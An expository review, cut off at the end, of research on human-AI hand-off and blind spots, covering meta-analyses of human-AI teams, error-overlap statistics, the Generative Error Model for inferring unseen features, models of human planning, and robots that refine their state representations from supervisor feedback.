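A human and an agent can share a blind spot even when each knows half of what matters. Suppose the right manoeuvre depends on whether there is an ambulance behind and a truck alongside, and each of the four combinations calls for a different one. The agent notices only the truck and assumes there is no ambulance, while the human notices only the ambulance and assumes there is no truck. If the combinations are equally common, the agent and the human are each right half the time. Always giving control to whichever of them is right would produce the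 right manoeuvre in three combinations out of four, but when both vehicles are present, both would choose wrongly. An agent that used both features could be right every time. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates the same limit with a classification task in which the machine sees one feature and the human sees the other.

In this case, the two classifiers might at least give a warning, because the ambulance raises the agent's estimated risk and the truck raises the human's. But the rule only compares the two risks, so it would give control to a driver with a 90% risk if the agent's was 95%. An engineer could add a third option, such as slowing down, for states in which both risks exceed a threshold.

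That safeguard fails if neither party uses the deciding feature. If both ignore a thin layer of ice, they choose the same action, and the method labels the state safe for both because they agree. More demonstrations would add more of these wrong labels.

The estimated proportions also leave out shared blind spots. Suppose the real shares are 50% safe for both, 20% human blind spots, 10% agent blind spots and 20% shared blind spots, and that neither training world contains the shared ones. The equations then give 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% for the first three groups. The missing 20% is spread over those groups, so the world looks safer than it is.

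How much a hand-off can reduce errors therefore depends on how much the agent's and the human's errors overlap. If the agent errs in 20% of situations and the human in 30%, a perfect hand-off, which fails only where both would err, makes no errors when the two sets don't overlap and errs in 6% of situations when the errors are independent. If the human errs wherever the agent does, the hand-off errs in 20% of situations, the same as the agent alone.

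### What happens with real people

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest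 that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These averages provide little evidence about hand-off, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

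An update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract their results. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of results that included how the AI performed alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, which is mildly encouraging for hand-off, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

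The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn the AI's weak points. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten told participants whether answers were right. When participants got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.3 above it, although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern could have another cause. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback teaches people little when the features that predict the outcome are missing. For example, a driver who can't see ice will learn that the road is sometimes dangerous but won't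 be able to tell when it is.

### Why perfect hand-off remains out of reach

Two studies measured the possible and actual gains from a hand-off. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions on knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Each human answer in the table is the most common one among several people. For the second study, the first four rows compare these answers with those of Anthropic's Sonnet.

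| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right, AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect hand-off | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Gain from actual hand-off | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The last row for Shi and colleagues is an average over 260 set-ups, which also include Google's Gemini, with each set-up compared with the better of the two parties. The figure is generous because it uses whichever hand-off rule did best on the test items in each set-up.

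Human and model errors overlapped substantially. In the second study, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap still left room for a gain of 12.7 points, so the main obstacle was identifying which items to hand over. The hand-off rules relied on confidence scores, and a model with a blind spot is confident where it is wrong. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

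People who saw an AI's answers made errors more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues compared people working alone with people who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and only 20.6% with it. The study did not establish cause, but the lower accuracy matters for hand-off, which needs people to be right where the AI is wrong.

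Xu and colleagues tried a more elaborate design, in which GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to a person. This helped with long documents but not with the deception tasks. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening. Because the model chose the questions, the people were never asked about the AI's behavior.

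Neither study tests the 2019 method, which would learn to predict who is likely to err based on features of the situation. Participants were also mostly laypeople, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. The second study does give a reason to keep people involved, because human and model errors were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). A person is therefore more likely than a second model to notice what the first one misses.

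### Agreement as weak evidence

Shared errors are a problem even for someone who combines two opinions rationally. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who can easily see how often the AI agrees with them but doesn't know how accurate it is. Let $\theta$ be the true value and $\phi_H$ the person's estimate of it. Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person thinks possible, and $\gamma$ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) If the errors are normally distributed, the person can be sure of gaining from the AI's estimate only if

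$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)} .$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If that share is 36% and $\delta$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.18. For a better judge with 10% noise and the same $\delta$, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.05. A skilled person therefore has less use for an AI of uncertain quality that makes the same mistakes.

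Byun and Wilder measured error correlations of 0.96 for forecasts of world events and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates the overlap in blind spots, because all forecasters make similar errors on an event that nobody could have foreseen. Telling the model to reason against the prevailing view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even with the negative correlation, the combined prediction had only about 6% less squared error than the best prediction from the human estimates alone.

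In medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult to diagnose on mammograms are also difficult for AI. It recommends that hospitals check whether clinicians and a model fail on the same cases, which separate accuracy figures can't show. Current reporting standards don't require this check.

People may also treat agreement as stronger evidence than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who assumes the AI's evidence is independent of their own. Suppose the person's evidence, the AI's evidence and what was known beforehand are all equally precise. If the evidence is independent, using the AI cuts the expected squared error from 1/2 to 1/3. As the AI's evidence overlaps more with the person's, the person double-counts more of it. In the paper's formula, the benefit disappears when the overlap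 reaches three quarters, and beyond that the person would do better to ignore the AI.

### Teaching people where a system fails

People who decide when to take over need to know the system's blind spots. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people these blind spots. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words. One rule was to ignore the AI on highways at night. Participants practised on an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the rule with more examples.

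The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images. People alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI alone 79.0%. People who saw the AI's answers scored 77.2% without this training and 82.6% with it. That difference was statistically significant, with about 50 participants in each group.

The training had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. Participants scored 75.0% without the training and 74.4% with it. Showing untrained participants a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question seemed to lower scores, to 69.8%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the training failed because the AI was so much better than the participants and its explanations were convincing.

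For road images, the algorithm finds its groups with CLIP, the image encoder that gives some clearly different pictures almost the same vector. The algorithm therefore can't isolate a group that CLIP doesn't distinguish from other images. People may also be slow to learn from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed more decisions to the AI when they believed it was accurate, but they revised those beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

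Letting the machine decide when to hand over control avoids this problem. However, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that research on this approach, known as learning to defer, commonly assumes that the person stays the same between training and use. A model of one driver's blind spots may be wrong for the next driver, or for the same driver late at night.

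### Designing an agent for the cases people hand over

An agent that performs best alone may be a poor partner. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and a machine that each see only some features of a situation and cannot tell apart situations where those features match. The person decides whether to hand over a case by comparing the machine's average performance with their own on cases that look the same to them.

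In an invented example loosely based on their model, an agent that books flights has to choose the most it will pay. The loss is the square of the difference between this limit and the ideal one. For business trips, the ideal limit is always 10 above the usual fare. For personal trips, it is 3 above or 3 below, depending on market trends that only the agent can see. Only the user knows which kind of trip it is. Both kinds of trip are equally common, as are both market trends.

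| Agent designed for | Agent's average loss alone | Trips the user hands over | Average loss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 27.25 | None | 4.5 |
| Personal trips only | 54.5 | Personal | 0 |

The agent designed for all trips compromises between business and personal trips, and its average loss on personal trips is 27.25. A user who always offers the usual fare for personal trips has a loss of only 9, so the user never hands one over to this agent. The agent designed for personal trips books them without any loss. It would do very badly with business trips, and on its own it is twice as bad as the first agent. But the user books business trips without any loss, so the user and this agent make no errors together.

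An engineer who tests the agent only by itself would choose the first design. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best partner can outperform the best stand-alone agent by an arbitrarily large margin, but that finding the best partner is NP-hard in general. A practical alternative is to release an agent, retrain it on the cases people hand over, and repeat. In their simulations, this often produced a good partner, though not always the best one. The process can get stuck because once users stop handing over a certain kind of case, the agent gets no more training on it, even if a better design would have led them to hand over those cases again.

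## Working out what an actor cannot see from its behaviour

The 2019 hand-off method doesn't separate a driver's slips from the driver's blind spots. Preventing the errors requires telling them apart, because the two need different remedies. Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with the Generative Error Model (GEM). In GEM, an observer watches an actor (a person, a robot or a trained agent) and infers which features of the world are missing from the actor's representation.

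In the 2018 work, an agent learned about its own blind spots from an oracle's judgements. In GEM, the observer does the learning. It already sees the true state and knows the right action in every state, so it only has to work out how those states look to the actor.

### The parts of the model

The simplest test of GEM uses a 10-by-10 grid with one object, which an agent should collect if it is green and avoid if it is red. The state has three features: the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance and the object's colour. The agent can't see colour. GEM traces a mistake through these steps:

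| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | All the features | 3 left, 2 up, red |
| Blind-spot vector $\mathbf{b}$ | One entry per feature, equal to 1 if the actor can't observe it | (0, 0, 1) |
| Observation $o$ | The real state with those features masked | 3 left, 2 up, colour unknown |
| Assumed state $s$ | The observation with the gaps filled in | 3 left, 2 up, green |
| Execution noise $\eta$ | The chance of a random action instead of the best one for the assumed state | 10% |
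| Action $a$ | What the actor does | Moves towards the object |
| Error $e$ | 1 if the action is unacceptable in the real state | 1 |

GEM uses an assumed state because the observer knows the best action only for complete states and can't look one up for an observation with a missing value. GEM fills in a value the actor might be assuming and looks up the best action for the resulting state.

Let $D$ be the record of the actor's behaviour, with a real state, an action and an error label for each step $i$. The probability of a blind-spot vector and a noise level, given the record, is

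$$P(\mathbf{b},\eta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\mathbf{b})\,P(\eta)\prod_i\sum_{s^i}P(s^i\mid o^i)\,\pi^{*}(a^i\mid s^i,\eta) .$$

Here $o^i$ is the real state at step $i$ after masking by $\mathbf{b}$, and $\pi^{*}(a\mid s,\eta)$ is the probability that an actor with noise $\eta$ takes action $a$ when it believes it is in state $s$. For each candidate vector and noise level, the observer calculates how probable each recorded action would be, averaging over what the actor might have assumed. It multiplies these probabilities together and weights the result by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. Dividing by the total for all candidates makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. The formula leaves out the error labels because the real state and the action already determine them.

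With three features there are only eight possible vectors, so the observer can calculate the sum exactly. For larger problems, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use collapsed Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with a random vector and noise level. It then repeats two steps many times: it draws a new vector conditional on the data and the current noise level, then a new noise level conditional on the data and the new vector. The share of draws in which a vector appears is the estimate of its probability.

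"Collapsed" means that the sampler sums over the observations and assumed states instead of drawing them too. If it drew them, it would get stuck, because once the current observation had a gap where the colour should be, only vectors with colour missing would fit, and the next draw could hardly change anything.

### Colour-blind or careless

Suppose an actor wrongly collects nine of ten red objects. It may be colour-blind, taking every object for green and otherwise doing the wrong thing 10% of the time. Or it may see colour perfectly well but be careless, with an error rate of 40%. Colour-blindness predicts a mistake at each red object with probability 0.9, and carelessness predicts one with probability 0.4. The data therefore favour colour-blindness by

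$$\frac{0.9^{9}\times 0.1}{0.4^{9}\times 0.6}\approx 246 \text{ to } 1 .$$

(This simplifies GEM a little, because a random action in GEM is sometimes the right one.)

How convinced the observer should be depends on the prior. If only one actor in a hundred is colour-blind, the odds after ten red objects are about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Good performance on green objects, where colour doesn't matter, is also evidence of colour-blindness rather than carelessness. A colour-blind actor with 10% noise gets only 10% of them wrong, while a careless one gets 40% wrong. If the actor also collects nine of ten green objects, the combined data favour colour-blindness by about 2,400 to 1, before accounting for the prior.

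### Results from a grid and a kitchen

In the grid test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a colour-blind agent that assumed every object was green and took 10% of its actions at random. After 100 recorded steps, GEM gave the true vector, with only colour missing, a probability of 70%. It was much less accurate on noise, where its most likely level was 40%, the highest available.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a high noise level makes almost any sequence of actions fairly easy to generate, and they suggest using more informative priors. Another possible cause, which they don't discuss, is that several routes across a grid are often equally short, so an observer that expects one particular move could mistake a harmless alternative for noise.

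An inaccurate noise estimate can still be useful if it absorbs errors that would otherwise look systematic. Leaving noise out of the model made the blind-spot estimates worse. When the agent's actual noise was 30%, a version of GEM with noise fixed at 1% attributed the random actions to additional blind spots, because 1% noise could not account for them. The version that estimated noise recovered the true vector.

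The second test was a kitchen task in which people could not tell the salt from the sugar. Participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then made 25 dishes from memory in random order, with a one-minute refresher after every five. The kitchen had 14 ingredients in 14 places. The true vector had two entries equal to 1, for the places of the salt and the sugar.

The researchers recorded 2,420 actions, and about 24% were errors. Confusions of salt and sugar made up 7.23% of all actions, and other mistakes, such as forgotten ingredients, made up 16.78%. So the observer had to find a systematic error among more than twice as many unrelated ones, separately for each participant.

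GEM identified the exact vector about 30% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time, because the researchers considered only the 470 vectors with at most three unobservable places. The measure is strict, since an answer that includes the salt but not the sugar counts as wrong. Still, a designer who relied on the most likely vector for one participant would usually get at least one place wrong. Combining the participants' data would probably have helped, because everyone in this kitchen had the same two places to confuse, but this would not work for blind spots that differ from person to person.

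Fixing the noise at 1% again gave very poor results. Fixing it at 20%, close to the true average, worked about as well as estimating it. GEM could also be used to infer what people assumed. It showed that people looking at the place where the salt stood most likely believed they were seeing sugar.

In the grid, the agent's actions matched the best policy for a green object about 80% of the time. GEM can't distinguish an actor that is unsure every time from one that assumes green eight times in ten and red the other two. It may also be wrong to suppose that an actor assumes any colour, since someone who can't perceive a colour may act only on what they do perceive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a variant that estimates the actor's policy directly from its observations, but it requires many more parameters and they did not test it.

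### When noise and blindness look the same

Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a blind spot with little noise and full sight with a lot of noise can explain the same data. This happens easily when the feature that would distinguish them is rare, as when an observer rides with a driver for a week and sees only one ambulance. Suppose an actor makes ten decisions, one about a red object and nine about green ones, and gets the red one and one of the green ones wrong. Colour-blindness with 10% noise makes this record about six times as likely as normal sight with 20% noise does. But if only one actor in ten is colour-blind, normal sight is still more probable.

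High noise makes the problem worse even when the feature is common. With 10% noise, it takes about three red objects on average to reach odds of 246 to 1 in favour of a colour-blind actor over one that sees colour and has the same noise. With 40% noise, it takes about 68 red objects.

In some cases, more data of the same kind would never help. An actor that collects six of every ten red objects could be colour-blind with an error rate of 40%, or it could see colour and have an error rate of 60%. Both explanations predict the same behaviour at red objects. GEM would return colour-blindness because its noise levels stop at 40%, and that limit is a strong prior. Data on green objects would distinguish the two explanations, since the colour-blind actor would get 60% of them right and the other only 40%.

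A less obvious assumption in GEM is that noise is equally likely everywhere. Suppose a participant memorised the recipe for one dish wrongly and leaves out the pepper every time. This error is as regular as one caused by a blind spot, but the participant can see the pepper. GEM doesn't model false beliefs about the task separately, so it has to treat the omission as noise or attribute it to an ingredient that the participant can't identify. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding further causes of error to the model, but note that this could make the causes even harder to tell apart.

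An observer can get a better prior by measuring noise separately, on tasks where the suspected feature doesn't matter. In the kitchen, the observer could first record how often each person makes mistakes in dishes without salt or sugar. The good results with noise fixed at 20% suggest this would be nearly as useful as estimating everything together.

Interventions are more direct. If an experimenter labels the jars, a person should stop confusing salt and sugar but still forget ingredients. Secretly swapping the two jars would be even more informative. Someone who always reaches for the left jar when they want salt would go from always wrong to always right, or the reverse, whereas the swap would make no difference to someone who could tell salt from sugar and was merely careless.

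The observer can also ask people what they are thinking. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects think-aloud records from people playing unfamiliar games, and the written reasoning of language models playing the same games. It sorts their errors into false beliefs about how the game works, failed plans, and inputs they didn't intend. A tentative guess doesn't count as a false belief until the player accepts it. Asking could help with the pepper, because the participant might recite the wrong recipe. People can't name a feature they don't know they are missing, but someone who says "now the sugar" while reaching for the salt shows the observer that they have confused the two.

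### Blindness or a different goal

A driver who doesn't make way for an ambulance may not have noticed it, or may not care. GEM avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the goal and the right policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is necessary. Even an observer who knew how an agent behaves in every situation couldn't uniquely separate its goals from the flaws in its planning, and preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

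Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show that ignoring an actor's blind spots can lead to wrong conclusions about its preferences. In their mazes, a simulated walker heads for a pink or a yellow goal past large blocks, some with notches it can pass through. One walker prefers pink but treats every block as solid. In two of three mazes, pink can be reached only through a notch, so the walker goes to yellow. An algorithm that infers only preferences concludes with confidence that the walker prefers yellow. An algorithm that also considers whether the walker knows about notches correctly infers that it prefers pink, helped by the third maze, where pink can be reached without them.

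Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. But they had read in the instructions that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have thought of this themselves.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that the goal is known and estimate what a driver tends to ignore. Their simulated drivers must get past ice, traffic cones and parked cars to reach a destination. Each driver forms a simplified picture of the road, which depends partly on how much each object matters and partly on a personal bias towards noticing or ignoring objects of that kind. The method estimated the biases about ice and cones well from 125 drives by each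 of 1,000 simulated drivers, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a heavy penalty that almost every driver takes parked cars into account, so the bias has little effect on behaviour.

The researchers also tried to explain one driver's behaviour in the usual way, by fitting an unknown reward and some noise. The driver was biased to ignore ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. The best-fitting model of the usual kind crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. In more realistic simulations, based on ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three other biases about how nearby vehicles were moving. Here too, the drivers were programs whose biases followed the form that the method assumed, and real drivers' biases may not follow it.

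Behaviour reveals a limitation only if the limitation changes what the actor does. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of agents with different fields of view in a grid. The network easily distinguished blind agents from those that saw a 3-by-3 area, but could barely tell a 7-by-7 view from a 9-by-9 one, because the two led to nearly the same behaviour.

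People can also have false beliefs because they were elsewhere when something changed. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a method that monitors a person in a household and infers what they believe about it. The method assumes that people perceive everything in view perfectly, so it could infer that someone doesn't know the salt has moved, but not that they can't tell salt from sugar.

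### What people leave out when they plan

People also ignore things that are in plain view, and often sensibly. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which parts of a problem to represent by weighing how much each part improves the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind. They call the theory value-guided construal, a construal being the simplified picture of the task. The value of a construal $c$ is

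$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c| ,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the simplified picture, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of things represented.

A planner in a maze loses one point for each step it takes and one for the effort of representing each obstacle. If leaving out obstacle A would make its route five steps longer, the planner should represent A, because this takes one point of effort and saves five. If obstacle B doesn't affect the route, the planner should leave it out.

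Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes that had seven movable obstacles, all fully visible. In one experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted their ratings fairly well. A harder test used obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. People had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed, and the theory again helped predict their memory.

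The researchers tested whether people simply remember what they look at or walk past. They showed new participants the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them an unrelated task. Another group followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped to explain the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups. In another version, people had to hover over hidden obstacles with a mouse to reveal them, and they tended to reveal those that were relevant according to the theory.

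One problem with the theory is that a planner would have to plan with all the obstacles to find out exactly which ones are safe to ignore, and that takes more work than the simplification saves. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people instead build their representation as they plan. They imagine moving along a route and look just ahead of their imagined position, adding an obstacle only when it gets in the way. They may later forget it.

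In Ho's mazes, the just-in-time theory and value-guided construal predicted memory about equally well, but the just-in-time theory better predicted which obstacles people would reveal with the mouse. Its correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 in the two mouse experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues then designed a test in which the theories make different predictions. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but made no difference to the bucket. Others could change the result a lot, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second kind, but people remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time theory predicts. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time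 theory and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

If Chen and colleagues are right, people may leave an object out without ever considering it, because the route they imagined didn't pass it. That is efficient in a static maze where they can look again at any time, but someone planning a drive may overlook a better road for the same reason.

*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* found that an obstacle's position also affects whether people notice it. They tend to notice irrelevant obstacles near relevant ones, as if attention spilled over. Their mental representations were closer to the theoretical ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Some people habitually concentrated on one side of the maze, even when both sides mattered. These imperfections did little harm, since participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds by a near-shortest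 route.

### Choosing to ignore and being unable to see

A person who ignores an obstacle in a visible maze can start taking it into account when the goal moves, but the colour-blind agent can't start using colour however much depends on it. An observer could therefore also test for a blind spot by making the suspected feature more important and checking whether the actor's behaviour changes. The simulated drivers with a bias against noticing parked cars would change their behaviour, because they pay attention when a crash is likely. GEM's blind-spot vector stays the same throughout the task, so it would misdescribe an actor whose attention shifts from one situation to the next.

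The test can fail, because people don't always change their picture when they should. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) reports two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, using mazes made of blocks with notches. Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the notches were of little use at first and people learned to ignore them. When the notches later offered shortcuts, people often still treated the blocks as solid.

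The researchers attribute this to the effort of switching from one picture to another. As an invented example, suppose that keeping track of notches takes 2 points of effort per maze and saves 3 steps, each worth a point, while switching takes 5 points once. With three mazes left, switching would gain 3 points and use 5, so it makes sense to keep ignoring the notches. With ten left, it would gain 10, so switching makes sense. But people have to notice that the notches have become useful before they can make this calculation, and ignoring the notches makes that harder. An observer can't tell from their behaviour whether they are ignoring the notches or can't see them.

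Showing the person the answer may distinguish the two. In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. Many failed because they saw the box only as a container for the tacks. The solution was to tack the empty box to the wall and stand the candle in it, and according to Ho, they all accepted this once they knew it. They had been able to represent the box as a shelf all along. By contrast, telling the colour-blind agent that one object is red would not help it recognise the next red object.

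## Adding the missing distinction

How to repair a blind spot depends on why the distinction is missing. More training won't help an agent whose sensors never register a feature, and a new sensor won't help if the agent already receives the feature but ignores it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues extend this to people in their paper on the Generative Error Model. A driver who can't see the car alongside needs a warning light or some other way to detect it. A driver who sees the car but makes careless mistakes may need practice, reminders or help paying attention.

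| Cause of the error | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the feature | A new sensor or data source | A microphone that picks up sirens |
| Only an earlier input contained it | Memory | Remembering an officer's signal once traffic hides the officer |
| The agent receives the feature but ignores it | Training in which the feature changes the best action | Demonstrations on roads with ambulances |
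| The agent has no room for it | More capacity, or a heavier penalty for the error in training | A fourth code for a fourth situation |
| Execution noise | Practice or reminders | A checklist for a cook who forgets ingredients |

An engineer who doesn't know the cause can narrow it down by training a separate classifier to tell ambulances from vans, using all the input the car receives. If the classifier fails despite plenty of examples, the input probably lacks the feature. If it succeeds, the sensors are good enough, and the next step is to retrain the car on roads where ambulances matter. If the error persists after retraining but disappears in a larger network, the likely cause is limited capacity. These tests require labelled ambulances, so they work only for a blind spot that someone has already found.

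An imperfect sensor can still help a lot. Suppose 1% of white vehicles are ambulances, and a new detector recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of vans for ambulances. Over 1,000 encounters, the car's best policy without the detector is to drive on every time, which earns a total reward of −10. With the detector, it earns about 800 out of a possible 1,000. Half of the remaining loss comes from the one ambulance that the detector misses. If the detector always misses the same kind of ambulance, such as those without the usual markings, the car still has a blind spot, though a smaller one.

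### What a randomised simulator can add

Engineers often try to prevent blind spots with domain randomisation, which means changing a simulator's settings at random between episodes. If $\xi$ stands for the settings, such as lighting, friction and traffic, and $p$ for the distribution the designers chose, the agent learns a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big],$$

where $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under those settings. The average covers only what the designers thought to vary. As Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out, people build simulators too, so simulators have gaps like any other model. Randomising a simulator that has no ambulances won't add any.

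Randomisation can make a blind spot worse. Suppose the designers paint every simulated vehicle in random colours and stripes so that the car won't rely on appearance. Because driving on is correct in the simulator whatever the stripes look like, the car learns that markings are irrelevant. Without any markings in the simulator, it would have learned nothing about them.

If the designers do include ambulances, they may want to make them more common than on real roads so that the car gets enough practice. This works well if the car can detect the markings, but otherwise it learns the wrong response to white vehicles. With ambulances at 5% in the simulator, the car learns to pull over for every white vehicle. On a road where the true share is 0.1%, doing so would average about −1.00 per encounter, compared with 0.90 for driving on.

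More varied training data may not be enough, even when researchers know what to vary. In the LIBERO-Plus study, varied demonstrations largely fixed a robot policy's problems with new camera viewpoints but helped little when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose.

### When consistent feedback looks random

A person's feedback can show that a representation is too coarse even if no designer suspected it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) considers a robot that can't tell push doors from other doors. If a supervisor consistently lets it open only push doors, the supervisor's answers look random to the robot. The robot can still learn how much independence to take given the distinctions it can make, but it may end up asking for help at every door.

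*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) treats apparent randomness as a sign of a missing feature. In its example, a supervisor approves half of a robot's requests to open closed doors. Once the robot takes the size of the door into account, it finds that the supervisor approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one.

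In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, published a year later, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues developed the method further and tested it on a physical robot. The robot can leave an action to a person, ask for approval first, act under supervision or act alone. It learns to predict the person's response in each state. Its planner uses only some of the features its sensors provide, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features.

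The method looks for states in which the robot cannot predict any one response with enough confidence. It then has to rule out chance mistakes by the supervisor. If a supervisor gives the correct response 95% of the time, one approval and one refusal in two requests is weak evidence, since a single mistake would produce that split about 10% of the time. Mistakes would produce five of each in only about one in 16,000 sets of ten requests. For a state that passes this check, the method ranks the unused features by how well they predict the responses. It trains a new predictor with each of the top features and adds the best one to the representation if it clearly improves predictions on data held back from training.

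In a simulation, a robot delivering packages around a campus at first represented only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered crosswalk visibility, the number of pedestrians, door size and whether the robot could push a door open. The robot had no sensor for pedestrians, but it had access to the time of day, which predicted how many there would be. The researchers also planted decoys, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building.

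Over 200 deliveries, the method added all four useful features. By the end, the robot chose the best level of independence in over 90% of the states it had visited and in nearly all states overall. The overall figure started at about 93% because most states contain no obstacle, so the amount of feedback is better evidence of improvement. Total feedback had begun to level off for this robot but kept rising at the same rate for a robot with a fixed representation.

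The physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, could open push doors but not pull doors. It first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type to its representation, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it hadn't yet learned whether the problem was pull doors in general or only that door. It finally took a longer route that had only push doors.

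Basich and colleagues prove that the process eventually leaves no inconsistent states. The main conditions are that the robot has access to every feature the person relies on and keeps getting feedback in every state. But the technical definition of "inconsistent" excludes the ambulance case. If 1% of white vehicles are ambulances, a supervisor approves driving on 99% of the time. That is more consistent than the 95% expected of the supervisor, so the method would never flag the state, and the car would keep its blind spot even though the theorem holds.

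### Learning that a feature exists

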